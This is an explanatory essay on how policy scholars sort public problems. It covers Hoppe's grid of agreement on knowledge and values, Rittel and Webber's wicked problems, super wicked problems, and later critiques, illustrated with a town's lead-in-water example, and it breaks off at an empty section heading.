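# Sorting policy problems by agreement on knowledge and values

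## Why sort policy problems by how much people agree?

A typology of policy problems sorts the problems that governments deal with. Some typologies sort them by subject (health, transport, defence) or by cost. One long-standing group sorts them by how far the people involved accept the same facts and want the same things. For example, people disagree about what abortion law should achieve, but hardly anyone disagrees about the purpose of resurfacing a road. Scholars in this tradition think the level of agreement should affect how a government makes its decisions.

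In *The social and political construction of public policy problems* (2011), Robert Hoppe, a policy scholar at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, traces the typology to a grid that James Thompson and Arthur Tuden published in 1959. He lists later users in business management, policy studies, organisation studies, and science and technology studies. He counts this wide reuse as evidence that the typology is valid, though it may show only that people find it useful.

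### A gap between "is" and "ought"

Hoppe defines a problem as a gap that people see between a moral standard and how the world is or will be. A *policy problem* is such a gap as seen by some group. For example, a lead level of 20 micrograms per litre in tap water is a measurement. It becomes a problem when somebody compares it with a standard, such as "children should not drink water that may harm their brains", and finds that the water falls short.

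The words "as some group sees it" matter because a problem, for Hoppe, is a claim on other people about how they should think of a situation and what they should do about it. He takes this view from the planning scholar Martin Krieger. It is easy to miss when tables in a government report make a problem look like a plain fact. Hoppe and Turnbull put the point more bluntly in *The politicality of problem structuring*: problems are judgements about situations, and the world does not contain them as objects. Lead does damage whatever people think of it, but people decide whether that damage counts as something to act on.

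A problem joins a fact to a standard, so Hoppe finds three things people must agree on to accept that the problem exists: the facts, the values, and the comparison of facts with values. Opponents can dispute any of the three. In the tap water case, a resident might dispute the facts by saying that the laboratory botched the samples. Another might dispute the standard by saying that the town has no business protecting adults who could buy a filter.

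Attacks on the comparison are harder to spot. Suppose everybody accepts both the reading and the health standard, but the water company objects to comparing them because its staff took the sample at dawn, after the water had stood in the pipe all night, while the standard concerns what a person drinks over a year.

Hoppe gives an example from Amsterdam in the late 1980s, where the city government saw preferential treatment of women as a means to equal treatment of the sexes, and support for that link was strong. A critic could have pointed to a gap between the programme and a norm of non-discrimination, but would have lost the political argument and, Hoppe adds, the court case. Which comparison prevails depends partly on who has the power to get it accepted.

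### Two axes and four types

The grid has two axes. *Agreement on knowledge* is the degree to which the parties accept the same claims about facts, causes and what would work. *Agreement on values* is the degree to which they accept the same aims, norms and priorities. There is no axis for comparing facts with values, so a dispute like the water company's has no cell of its own. Usually someone can recast it as a dispute about facts (how much of the dawn water do people drink?) or about values (how cautious should a standard be?), which may be why few people miss a third axis.

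| | Parties agree on values | Parties disagree on values |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties agree on knowledge** | Structured problem | Moderately structured problem, means agreed |
| **Knowledge is uncertain or in dispute** | Moderately structured problem, ends agreed | Unstructured problem |

The labels are lightly adapted from Hoppe and his colleague Matthijs Hisschemöller. In the two middle types, the last words of the label name what the parties share. In "ends agreed" problems they want the same thing but do not know how to get it, and in "means agreed" problems they know what would work but disagree about what they want.

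Writers label the knowledge axis in two ways. Hoppe uses "certainty", meaning how far policymakers trust the knowledge they have. Tuinstra and de Wit, in *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch Open Universiteit, write "consensus" on both axes of their diagram. The two labels differ when everyone agrees that nobody knows what causes a problem or how to fix it. The parties have a consensus, but there is no claim about causes or remedies for them to accept, so the case belongs in the lower row. Neither label requires the knowledge to be true, so if a whole town is sure of the same wrong explanation, its problem stays in the upper row until someone discovers the error.

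In *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, Hoppe (2018) places interests and emotions on the value axis, along with norms and principles. A landlord who does not want to pay for new pipes therefore adds to the disagreement on values, even if the refusal has no moral basis. Hoppe concedes that the line between facts and values is philosophically suspect, but keeps it because scientific bodies, parliaments and ministries divide their work along it.

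### One town, four problems

Suppose a town tests its tap water and finds lead at some kitchen taps. The versions of this story that follow differ only in what people know and want, while the readings and the harm lead does to children stay the same.

In the easiest version, the water company's records show that 300 houses still get water through lead service lines, the short pipes that join a house to the main under the street. Everyone agrees that the lead comes from these pipes and that replacing them would remove it. Everyone wants it gone, the company has the money to replace all 300 lines in one summer, and nobody objects to adding the cost to the general water bill. This is a *structured problem*. The work may be hard (traffic diversions, a shortage of plumbers), but engineers can do it without first asking the town what it wants. Hoppe compares such a problem to a puzzle with all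 its pieces supplied and a single correct arrangement. Difficulty alone does not move a problem out of this cell. Hoppe counts putting a man on the moon as structured, even though it was extremely complex.

Without the records, the cause is uncertain. Lead turns up at one tap but not next door, and it is high in March but gone in May. An engineer suspects forgotten lead service lines. A chemist suspects a recent change in treatment, which may have made the water more corrosive. A plumber blames the solder and brass fittings inside the houses. Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy, so digging up the streets might be expensive and leave the lead in the water. Since the residents all still want safe water, and want it equally badly, this is a *moderately structured problem, ends agreed*. They will argue about which tests to run, and perhaps about who bears the loss if the digging proves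 useless, and Hoppe describes both arguments as typical of this type of problem.

The problem changes if the company has its records and knows which 300 lines to replace, but can pay for only 100 this year. People then disagree about whether to start with households with infants or the streets with the highest readings. Half of each line runs under private land, so they also disagree about whether the owner should pay for that half or all customers should share the cost, including those who replaced their own pipes years ago. The town now has a *moderately structured problem, means agreed*, and more tests would not resolve it because everyone already has the facts and still disagrees. People also argued about money when the source was unknown, but that dispute was over who should carry the risk of a wrong guess, and it would fade once somebody found the source.

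In the last version, nobody knows the source and the residents want different things. Some want the lead out whatever it costs. Some object to any new chemical in the supply, so they reject the corrosion inhibitor the chemist wants to try. A tenants' group thinks the water is a side issue and the real problem is landlords who neglect old houses, including the lead paint in them. Others blame the sale of the water company to private investors. These people are asking different questions, so they cannot agree on which facts would matter. This is an *unstructured problem*, close to what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a wicked problem. In Hoppe's terms, people now fight over which pieces belong to the puzzle as well as how to arrange them.

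A real town could pass through several of these cells in a year. A laboratory might trace the source, and the bill for the pipes might then start the fight over who pays. Hoppe and Turnbull expect such movement. They say the same cluster of problems can look unstructured at one time and structured at another, and any structure lasts only as long as a dominant group keeps defining the problem that way.

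### Matching the procedure to the problem

The schemes share the advice that the type of problem should determine who decides and which *decision procedure* they use. A decision procedure is a way of reaching a choice, such as calculation by experts, voting, bargaining or public deliberation.

Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values need different methods. A town could hold a referendum on where its lead comes from, but a majority for the solder theory would not make it true. It could also ask its engineers whether infants or long-standing customers deserve new pipes first, but no measurement would give them the answer. In *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2022), Head explains this limit by citing Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice, who held that applied research can help people choose the means to a clear end but has no technique for resolving a conflict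 between ends.

Head also reports a version of the advice from Ronald Heifetz, who developed it at Harvard's Kennedy School. When the relevant people agree on both the problem and the solution, Heifetz would leave the work to managers and experts. When they agree on the problem but are unsure of the solution, a wider circle of experts and stakeholders (people with something to gain or lose) should try provisional remedies and revise them as everyone learns. When both are uncertain, Heifetz recommends continuous discussion among stakeholders and experts that relies heavily on feedback. This list has no obvious place for the town that knows which pipes to replace but cannot agree on whose to replace first, which is a good reason to prefer a grid with two axes to a single scale from easy to hard.

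Tuinstra and de Wit give scientists a different role for each type of problem: problem solver for structured problems, advocate where people agree on the ends, mediator where they agree on the means, and problem recogniser for unstructured problems. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, propose which types of collaboration suit which types of problem. Hoppe (2022), in *The plural democracies of problems*, makes the most ambitious use of the types by applying them to whole political systems. Hoppe argues that representative democracies are good at routine bargaining and at handing standard cases to professionals and courts, but seem worse equipped for ethically divisive or unstructured problems, and so need several modes of democratic governance.

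### Describing, predicting, prescribing

Giving this kind of advice requires more of a typology than sorting problems does. Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012), in *Putting Typologies to Work*, distinguish descriptive typologies from explanatory ones. In a descriptive typology, the rows and columns define a concept, and each cell names a combination. Used this way, the grid cannot be false, because "structured problem" means high agreement on both knowledge and values. A critic can object only that the distinction is useless or that nobody can apply it.

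In an explanatory typology, the rows and columns are causes and the cells contain predicted outcomes, which evidence can contradict. If someone predicted that unstructured problems produce longer public quarrels than structured ones, a researcher could look for towns that disagreed about both knowledge and values but settled the matter in a month. Policymakers have little time and attention to spare, and they want decisions that the people they answer to will accept. Hoppe therefore predicts that they will prefer to see their problems as structured, will fall back on one of the moderately structured types when conflict or complexity forces them to, and will be slow to admit, even to themselves, that a problem is unstructured.

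Recommending how to decide a policy problem requires a view of what makes a decision good, as well as an accurate sorting of the problem. Two councillors might agree on which cell the lead problem belongs in, and on what a public assembly and an expert panel would each bring about, but still disagree about which to use because one wants the lead removed by winter and the other wants the residents to accept the result. Hoppe presented the typology in 2011 only as a heuristic for analysing how authorities design policy.

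Hoppe also calls the four types *ideal types*, a term from the sociologist Max Weber. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Weber meant a mental construct that a scholar makes by "one-sided accentuation of one or more points of view", and that exists nowhere in reality in its pure form. "Ideal" does not mean desirable here. An ideal type has to be adequate for the purpose of the inquiry, but it does not have to closely resemble any actual case.

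Each of the four versions of the tap-water story fits one type neatly because it is invented. In a real town, most people might accept the diagnosis of the pipes while a few insisted that solder was to blame, and the council might consider the problem structured while the tenants disagreed. Hoppe recognises that the axes are matters of degree, that real cases are often hybrids, and that different people will classify the same situation differently. Tuinstra and de Wit likewise warn their students that nobody can simply assign a given problem to one quadrant.

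An ideal type can still be useful in such a town. Comparing the messy case with the pure ones might show the council that it has been treating two questions as one, where the lead comes from and who should pay, and that laboratory work can help only with the first. But because the types are allowed to fit loosely, a case that fits badly never counts as evidence against the grid. Anyone who wants to defend the grid's advice therefore needs other evidence, for instance that towns which followed the advice did better than towns which ignored it.

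## What did Rittel and Webber mean by a wicked problem?

Horst Rittel, a professor of design at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the term *wicked problem* in a seminar in 1967. It is the best-known term in this literature, although it did not come from a grid. According to Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018), it first appeared in the academic literature that December, in a guest editorial for *Management Science* by C. West Churchman, a systems theorist also at Berkeley. In *Wicked Problems*, Churchman (1967) passed on Rittel's description of a class of social problems that have no clear formulation, where the information is confusing, the many clients and decision-makers have conflicting values, and nobody can follow the effects of an action through the whole system.

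Rittel took several years to publish the argument himself. He and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning at Berkeley, reworked a paper from a December 1969 scientific meeting in Boston into the article that people now cite, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Between the meeting and the article, Rittel lectured on the subject in Karlsruhe. The published lecture, *On the Planning Crisis*, has fuller versions of several of the article's arguments.

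Rittel and Webber were criticising *systems analysis*, a method best known from defence and space projects. Rittel summarised it as a sequence of steps: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, generate solutions, pick the best one, carry it out, test it and modify it. He granted that NASA could not have flown its missions without systems analysis. But people had since proposed using it on cities, health care and law enforcement, where he thought the results ranged from disappointment to outright failure.

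Rittel and Webber open their article by describing how the public, too, had lost patience with professionals. The professionals' clients were protesting in the courts and the streets about where highways went, how the police behaved and what schools taught. Rittel and Webber found the timing odd, because the professions had only recently become good at their work. They argue that professionals had finished the relatively easy jobs, such as paving streets and piping in clean water, which most people seemed to want. The remaining questions, about who gains and who loses, were harder, and people in the country increasingly wanted different things. Rittel and Webber only sketch this history, and they give no data to show that people had agreed about the earlier jobs.

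Rittel and Webber thought professionals had mistaken wicked problems for tame ones. A *tame problem* is one that somebody can state in full and whose solution others can check. Their examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and finding checkmate in five moves. Tame problems can be very difficult. A *wicked problem* has no complete statement and no agreed way to check a solution. By "wicked" they meant something like "malignant" or "tricky", not that anyone involved was evil.

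### Stating a problem and choosing a solution

Rittel and Webber give wicked problems ten properties. Their argument depends mostly on the first, which is that nobody can state a wicked problem definitively, because stating it and solving it are the same process. They use poverty as their example. If poverty means low income, the cause might be a weak regional economy, a lack of skills among workers, or poor health. If workers lack skills, the problem extends to the schools, and then somebody has to ask what is wrong with the schools. When analysts settle on a cause, they also decide where to act. If they trace poverty to deficient mental health services, they will want better services, and if they trace that deficiency to a lack of community centres, they will want community centres.

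In the lecture, Rittel reached the same conclusion by asking what information a problem-solver needs. Suppose a manager writes down the question of whether the company should add a new product, gives it to a capable person and locks that person in a room. The person will soon need to come out to ask about markets and existing production. Later the person decides that the product needs five new machines, and has to find out whether the building can carry their weight. Nobody would have thought to include the building's strength in the original statement. To supply all the information at the start, the manager would have had to think of every possible solution, and could then have solved the problem without help.

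The story of the machines shows that new questions come up as a solution takes shape, so people have to revise their statement of the problem as they go. A method that requires them to finish understanding the problem before they start generating solutions will therefore fail. But the story does not show that understanding and solving are identical. The person behind the door understood a good deal about the company's problem before choosing any machines. A chemist also chooses each test based on the last result, yet Rittel and Webber count chemical analysis as tame.

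The poverty example is meant to show that the problem and its solution are the same, but it does so through its wording. The phrase "a lack of community centres" already names the remedy. Rittel and Webber partly concede this when they call the step from deficient services to better services trivial. Other statements leave the remedy open. "Too many children here go to school hungry" does not specify whether to raise wages or serve breakfast. Even a known cause may not determine the solution. People know that slipping faults cause earthquakes, but they cannot stop the slipping, so they strengthen their buildings. In the town with lead in its water, the engineer, the chemist and the plumber could still disagree about the source while the council gave every household a filter.

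A weaker claim still holds, that the way a problem is stated makes some solutions look natural and others easy to overlook. If "forgotten lead pipes" is on the council's agenda, the meeting will be about digging, and somebody will have to make an effort to bring up filters. People can correct this by revising the statement, but that is easy only before anything has been built. A city that opens a freeway and then realises that it needed better buses can restate its problem, but it still has the freeway. So much of the practical importance of the argument about formulation depends on a separate claim, that planners cannot undo what they do.

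### The other nine properties

Six of the ten properties concern what people can know, one concerns values, and three concern what is at stake when somebody acts. Rittel and Webber do not group them this way, and the division is rough, because people's values also affect which explanation of crime they find plausible.

On the side of knowledge, wicked problems have no *stopping rule* (property 2). A chess player who finds the mate knows the work is over, but planners can always look for something better, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Rittel argued that every consequence has further consequences, with no logical point at which to stop tracing them. An economist might reply that planners should stop when more analysis would probably cost more than it gains. Rittel's answer was that estimating the gain is itself work, so planners should first estimate whether that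 estimate is worth making, and so on without end. In practice people cut this short with a rough guess, which supports his view that the decision to stop is a judgement.

It is also impossible to list all the possible solutions to a wicked problem (property 6). In chess, the rules give a player only twenty possible opening moves. For street crime, Rittel and Webber suggest disarming the police, repealing the laws against car theft, shooting all criminals, and giving would-be thieves free loot. Some of these are jokes, but no rules exclude them, so somebody has to judge which ideas deserve attention and whether to keep looking for more.

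People can also explain the same problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose shapes what they do about it (property 9). Street crime might come from too few police, too many police, too many guns or too little opportunity. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that blames a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests rise, but offences also rise, slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too soon to tell. Rittel and Webber conclude that nobody can test the explanation decisively. This is too strong as a general rule, because researchers can sometimes compare similar places with and without a policy. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos make this objection in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*,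 citing field experiments on ways to reduce poverty.

Every wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another one (property 8). Street crime might be a symptom of poverty, and poverty of something else. Broader problems are harder to do anything about, but a narrow fix can make the broader problem worse. For instance, computerising an office's paperwork saves money but may make the office harder to reorganise, because the software fixes the old arrangement in place. Rittel and Webber advise planners to work on a problem at the highest level they can. They add that members of an organisation tend to see its problems at too low a level, so a police chief asked about the problems of the police will probably request better equipment.

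The last of the properties about knowledge is that every wicked problem is "essentially unique" (property 7). Rittel and Webber mean that however many similarities two problems share, some further difference may always outweigh them all. A city planning a subway may look much like San Francisco, but they would advise against copying San Francisco's solutions, because the city's residents may differ in how they commute or where they live.

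Property 3, the one that concerns values, is that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, never true or false. Anyone who knows the rules can check the solution to an equation. Many people are entitled to judge a freeway plan, but they judge it by their own interests and ideals, and none of them has the power to decide what counts as correct. This argument conflates two claims, that there is no correct answer and that nobody has the authority to declare one. Disagreement supports the second claim much better than the first, because people also disagree about plain facts. A plan also contains claims that are true or false, such as how many minutes the freeway would save.

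Only one of the ten properties concerns values, but Rittel and Webber discuss them at length after the list. They write that Americans had recently agreed almost unanimously that full employment, high productivity and plenty of consumer goods would make everybody better off. Then people began to worry about pollution, and some of those who had grown up with the goods turned against them. With so many groups wanting different things, Rittel and Webber could find no theory for deciding which outcome is best for society as a whole, and they suspected this was the most wicked difficulty of all.

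Some of the properties concern the stakes. Rittel and Webber claim that nobody can ever finish testing a solution (property 4), because its effects spread for years through many lives and a late one may outweigh all the early benefits. Every attempt therefore counts (property 5). A lost chess game seldom matters to anyone but the players, but planners cannot easily undo a freeway built as a trial, and children carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adulthood. For the same reason, the planner "has no right to be wrong" (property 10). Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis later fails, but planners answer for what their plans do to people.

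Irreversibility varies more than this suggests. One of Rittel and Webber's own examples of a wicked problem is adjusting a tax rate, which a legislature can change again the next year. Some people will have paid more in the meantime, and a few may have moved or closed a business, so the first attempt has lasting effects, but smaller ones than a freeway has. The grid from the previous section has no axis for reversibility. Two towns whose residents agree to the same degree on facts and aims belong in the same cell, even if only one of them can reverse its decision.

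### A very large category

McCall and Burge (2016), in *Untangling wicked problems*, complain that several later authors have interpreted the theory in ways that conflict with what Rittel and Webber wrote. For example, people now often reserve the word "wicked" for the great problems of the age, such as climate change, but Rittel and Webber applied it to nearly all public policy issues, even the tax rate. Churchman left the 1967 discussion with the impression that non-wicked problems exist only in the world of play, in which he included nursery schools and universities. Rittel told an audience in Karlsruhe concerned with business productivity that all their problems were wicked.

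Rittel and Webber take their examples of tame problems from mathematics, chemistry and chess, so their contrast separates policy problems from puzzles but does little to sort policy problems from one another. Sewers and paved streets come closest to being tame policy problems, but Rittel and Webber write only that these "appeared" to be matters of consensus. Hoppe's grid has a cell for a town that knows about its 300 lead pipes and agrees to replace them. On Rittel and Webber's account, the same town probably has a wicked problem if even one resident questions why everybody should pay. Using "wicked" to mean "unstructured" therefore narrows the category from nearly every policy problem to one of the grid's four cells.

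If every wicked problem is unique, it is hard to match procedures to types of problem. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) credits Rittel and Webber with being among the first to urge policymakers to fit their decision tools to the problems they face. But Rittel and Webber deny that wicked problems form classes whose members can be solved on the same principles. They say that part of the art of handling such problems is "not knowing too early which type of solution to apply". If that is right, a government that learns a problem is wicked knows that the methods for tame problems will fail, but knows little about what will work.

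A defender of matching can answer that a decision procedure is not a solution. A city could reject San Francisco's subway design and still hold hearings the way San Francisco did. Rittel and Webber also need this distinction, because they recommend a single way of planning for all wicked problems. But their reason for calling each wicked problem unique applies to procedures too. Public hearings that worked in one city may fail in another where a single employer can intimidate the witnesses.

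The stronger reply is that the possibility of an overriding difference is not evidence that one exists. Patients also differ in ways that occasionally matter enormously, and doctors still treat them by diagnosis while watching for exceptions. Whether governments can do something similar depends on how often exceptions occur, and Rittel and Webber give no figures. But if they are right that nearly every policy problem is wicked, matching procedures to types of problem would make little difference, since nearly every problem would get the same procedure.

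### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber give that procedure only a few lines in the article. They want planning to be an argument in which the participants criticise each other's judgements and gradually form a picture of the problem and the solution together. Rittel had described it more fully in Karlsruhe. Somebody raises a question, such as where to put a new factory. People take positions and give reasons for and against each site, and anyone may object that the question is wrong because the company should not build a factory at all. When they have chosen a site, they argue about the next question in the same way, perhaps whether the building should have one storey or two.

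Rittel had reasons besides fairness for wanting the people affected by a plan to take part in making it. He thought that no single person has all the knowledge a wicked problem requires, and that those who will live with the result often know the most. He called this the "symmetry of ignorance", meaning that nobody knows better because of a degree or a job title. He also observed that nobody likes being "planned at". In American urban renewal projects, he said, residents rebelled against pleasant new buildings because officials had imposed them. Lastly, every step in a plan depends on somebody's view of what ought to happen. Outsiders cannot recover those views from the finished plan, so the participants need to state them openly as they plan.

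The symmetry of ignorance goes too far, and Rittel admitted in the same passage that he was exaggerating on purpose. In the tap-water town, the tenants know which landlords ignore complaints, but the chemist knows much more about corrosion than they do. Rittel's planner is an expert only in running the discussion, which leaves no obvious role for the chemist's knowledge.

Rittel thought that argument would help people understand why others judge a plan as they do, and would make agreement more likely but not certain. If people understand each other and still want different things, somebody has to take a vote, strike a bargain or let the mayor decide. Rittel's method is better for clarifying what a group has to decide than for reaching the decision, because he says that the process moves on "after a decision is taken" but does not say how the group takes it.

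Rittel and Webber argue that handing the choice to experts would not remove the difficulty, because an expert who picks among contested aims is also acting politically. The article ends without claiming that any approach can settle what is good for society or fair to its members.

### Taming a problem too early

Rittel and Webber call it morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, or to tame one prematurely. Churchman had made the accusation more sharply in 1967 against his own field, operations research, which uses mathematical models to find the best way of running an organisation. Its practitioners tend to solve the part of a problem that they can and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman said that this tames only the growl, so that the beast now bites without warning. An honest researcher could tell the manager that only part of the problem had been solved,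 but Churchman doubted that this would help, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection would still give the impression that most of it was under control.

Churchman held that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, does wrong. Taken literally, this means that almost everyone who works on such a problem does wrong, because hardly anyone can tame the whole of one. Churchman expected many of his colleagues to find the rule ridiculous. He ended by asking, more usefully, whether researchers have done enough when they have protected themselves legally, or whether they owe the manager a real understanding of what remains unsolved.

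The word "prematurely" makes Rittel and Webber's version easier to accept, since it implies that people may eventually tame a problem. They accept that operations research becomes usable once people have made the most important decisions. An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, a list of constraints and a measure of success, and they regard choosing these as the wicked part. Rittel gives the example of a company that carries prefabricated building parts by truck. The lowest underpass in the area seems to limit the height of the parts, but the company could pay to raise the underpass or fly the parts over it by helicopter. When its analysts enter the height as a constraint, they have decided, perhaps without noticing, to leave the underpass alone.

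The example shows what to look for, but Rittel and Webber offer no test for when planners have argued enough and may start to calculate. Without one, anybody who dislikes a result can say the calculation was premature.

### Super wicked problems

Levin and colleagues think the description of a wicked problem arguably fits most policy problems, so it doesn't distinguish climate change from them. They introduced the term *super wicked* in 2007 for problems with four further features, and developed the idea in their 2012 article.

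Time to limit climate change is running out. Americans who failed to win universal health care in 1993 could try again under President Obama, but if efforts to limit climate change fail, the damage may be too great to stop or reverse by the time anyone tries again.

The people who want to end the problem also help to cause it. Everyone who worries about climate change, for example, has contributed to it. By one estimate, homes produce roughly 17 per cent of United States carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles produce 20 per cent.

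The central authority that could deal with the problem is weak or does not exist. No government controls all the choices that affect the climate, so states have to coordinate with each other and across many industries.

Governments and voters also discount the future irrationally, partly because of the other three features. Levin and colleagues compare them to smokers who know the risks and smoke anyway. A smoker may not much care whether he gets a cigarette in a year or in a year and a day, but he cares a great deal whether he gets it now or tomorrow. Similarly, a government promises cuts for a later decade, then finds them too expensive when that decade arrives.

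These features mostly describe the people who have to act and the conditions they act in, although the name suggests an extreme case of wickedness. Levin and colleagues call climate science well developed and report that decision-makers generally agree on keeping warming below 2 °C. They also call the natural environment the "final arbiter" of whether a policy is adequate, whereas Rittel and Webber held that wicked problems have no final test. A problem could have all four features even if everyone agreed on its cause and the target but kept putting off the work.

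Levin and colleagues also propose a different remedy from Rittel's. They want governments to bind their future selves, much as a smoker who wants to quit can pay a friend on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday. Rittel and Webber treated irreversibility as a danger of planning, but Levin and colleagues want to create some of it deliberately. They reject policies that require everybody to change at once, because such policies either fail to win support or cause a shock that derails them. They would start with measures that are hard to reverse, even if they cover only a small group at first, and design them to win supporters and extend to more people over time.

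## Are wicked problems a distinct kind or a matter of degree?

Rittel and Webber wrote as though problems were either tame or wicked. If they were right, a government only needs to find out which kind it has. If wickedness comes in degrees, the government needs a way to measure it, and may find that a problem is wicked in one respect and ordinary in another.

Scholars were slow to take up the term "wicked problem". In *Wicked problems*, Lönngren and van Poeck (2021) searched the Scopus database and found fewer than ten papers a year using it between 1973 and 2001, but more than 200 in 2017. The term is still used in advice to governments, such as Gluckman's (2025) *Wicked problems, policy and politics*, a commentary on making New Zealand's policymaking more consensual. Complaints about the term grew as it spread. In *A critical assessment of the wicked problem concept*, the introduction to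 a special issue of the journal *Policy and Society*, Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (2019) wrote that the concept had inspired research in many fields but had also added to the confusion.

### How many of the ten properties?

The political scientist Guy Peters complained in 2017 that scholars were calling almost any difficult problem wicked. On a strict reading, a problem must have all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties to count as wicked, and Peters thought few would qualify. His example was food policy, which he had called wicked himself three years earlier. People argue about genetically modified crops and safety rules, but he thought the underlying question was clear: how to grow enough safe and nutritious food for a growing population. He also thought it had a true solution, reached when everybody has enough to eat. Many ordinary problems, however, have one or two of the properties.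 For instance, most social programmes are partly experiments, because nobody can be sure in advance that they will work.

Peters saw a difficulty with his own example. Someone who distrusts modified crops could deny that feeding everyone with them is a true solution, and no rules exist for deciding whether a problem has a given property. Arrhenius and Roussos, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies, conclude more harshly that all societal problems are wicked on a broad reading of the list and almost none are on a narrow one. Several authors have tried to shorten the list, but many of these rival definitions now have hundreds of citations each, so a reader told that a problem is "wicked" still has to find out in which sense. This vagueness explains how Peters could find hardly any wicked problems when Rittel and Webber had considered nearly all problems wicked.

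A defender of wicked problems as a distinct kind could stop requiring all ten properties. Peters considers counting a problem as wicked if it sufficiently resembles the standard cases, or if it has one central property, such as the lack of a clear solution. He also suggests something like a Guttman scale, which would make wickedness a single quantity by ordering the properties so that any problem with a later property also has all the earlier ones.

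The ten properties don't seem to rise and fall together, though. People disagree bitterly about a tax rate, but it is fairly easy to change. Everybody in a valley may want a dam, but nobody can predict its effect on the river or undo it afterwards. It makes little sense to ask which of the two problems is more wicked. If such cases are common, wickedness is a matter of degree on several scales, and a total score would hide how a problem rates on each one, which is what an official most needs to know.

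Peters also had questions added to an expert survey run by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, asking how wicked, or at least how hard to manage, respondents considered environmental problems, social policy problems and policymaking in general. The answers averaged around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and did not differ significantly between world regions. The experts considered environmental problems no harder than social ones, although writers on wicked problems often treat climate change as the standard case. Peters called this work extremely preliminary. In a later survey of policy experts, *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (Peters and Tarpey, 2019) found few if any problems that respondents saw as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. It concluded that the concept does not sort problems strictly, but that its individual attributes can still help people understand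 a problem and design a response.

These surveys measure what experts believe, and the first survey's questions were very general. "Environmental problems" covers litter as well as climate change, so an average of 4.5 may not be accurate for either. Respondents may also have taken "wicked" to mean merely difficult, which is why Peters proposed giving a definition to half of a future sample. Still, if wicked problems formed a distinct class with all ten properties, specialists should have recognised more of them.

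### Does science make a problem tame?

Rittel and Webber contrasted social problems with those of science and engineering. Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined three disputes in which scientific knowledge is central: climate change, genetically modified foods, and hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil or gas by cracking rock with pressurised fluid. They argue that any policy problem can have wicked tendencies, however much scientific information the decision-makers have, and that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve it.

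All three cases were already well-known controversies, so they cannot show how often this happens. Governments set thousands of technical standards that nobody outside the trade hears about. But the cases do show that a problem can involve a lot of science and still divide people.

Arrhenius and Roussos instead challenge the contrast between wicked and tame problems by denying that science is tame. Their example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the amount the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. How researchers model it affects later results that matter morally and politically, even though it looks like a purely technical quantity. Arrhenius and Roussos add that the natural sciences also have problems that are hard to define and have no clear test for a solution.

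A defender of the distinction can accept all of this. Rittel and Webber could be wrong about science and right about planning, and if scientists also face problems without clear tests, wicked problems are more common than Rittel and Webber thought. But the defender can then no longer draw a useful boundary between wicked and tame problems, because if much of science is wicked, little besides chess and textbook exercises is tame.

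### How problems acquire a structure

Hoppe and Turnbull report that Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1973 that most problems are ill-structured, and that well-structured problems are ill-structured ones people have already worked on. He used this to explain why textbook exercises look so different from other problems. In his account, professionals spend a long time breaking a problem into parts and adding constraints until it becomes an exercise they can teach to students, and by then hardly anyone remembers the original question.

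An engineer who replaces a water pipe today, for example, can look up the permitted materials, depth and pressure. Earlier engineers had to work these out, and they also had to decide what mattered, such as cost, leaks or poisoning. On Simon's view, Rittel and Webber were comparing problems at different stages of being worked out and mistook this for a difference in kind.

However, adding constraints does not always settle a disagreement. If the council in the tap-water town rules that households with infants get new pipes first, only scheduling remains and the problem becomes well-structured, but the people at the back of the queue may still think the rule unfair. Hoppe and Turnbull recognise that people in power can repress the open questions in a problem without resolving them.

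Turnbull and Hoppe reject the concept of wicked problems altogether in an earlier article, *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018). They argue that policy scholars already had better accounts of public problems before Rittel and Webber wrote. They treat a problem as a question and a policy as an answer to it, and they replace wickedness with a scale they call *problematicity*. Problematicity is low when an answer is so well accepted that people stop asking, and high when every answer is so weak that people keep returning to the question.

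Turnbull and Hoppe equate problematicity with the distance between the people asking the questions. They mean mainly *political distance*, or how far apart people are in their ideas, interests, institutions and practices. They claim that problematicity is high only when people explicitly keep these distances wide, so that even partial answers are out of reach. Officials can reduce it by closing some sub-questions, opening others and bargaining over the rest. For example, the town council might leave open who is to blame for the lead and get everyone to agree on water filters for homes with small children.

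The word "only" makes the claim too strong. Suppose everybody in the town wants the lead gone and trusts the same chemist, but the chemist doesn't know where it comes from. There is no political distance between the residents, but they still have no answer. Hoppe and Turnbull's later paper handles this case better because it treats uncertainty about knowledge separately from disagreement about norms, as Hoppe's grid does.

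In the later paper, Hoppe and Turnbull also deny that wickedness belongs to a class of problems "out there". Any problem that people question thoroughly will look wicked, they argue, unless those people have a plausible way to reduce the uncertainty and a legitimate way to reduce the distance between themselves. The policy theorist Carol Bacchi (2018) makes a related objection in *troubling wicked problems*. She argues that the term implies problems are fixed and self-evident, even while describing them as complex, and so encourages people to think of policy as a reaction to problems that already exist.

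Even if problems exist only in people's judgements, someone can still be wrong about how structured a problem is. Hoppe and Turnbull themselves discuss people who deliberately present an ill-structured problem as a well-structured one. Such a presentation has to misrepresent something, and it can misrepresent how much people disagree. A council that decides to treat its lead problem as settled does not make the tenants agree by doing so. A researcher could therefore still investigate the degree of agreement, even if wickedness is not a property of the lead or the pipes.

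### Scales in place of two boxes

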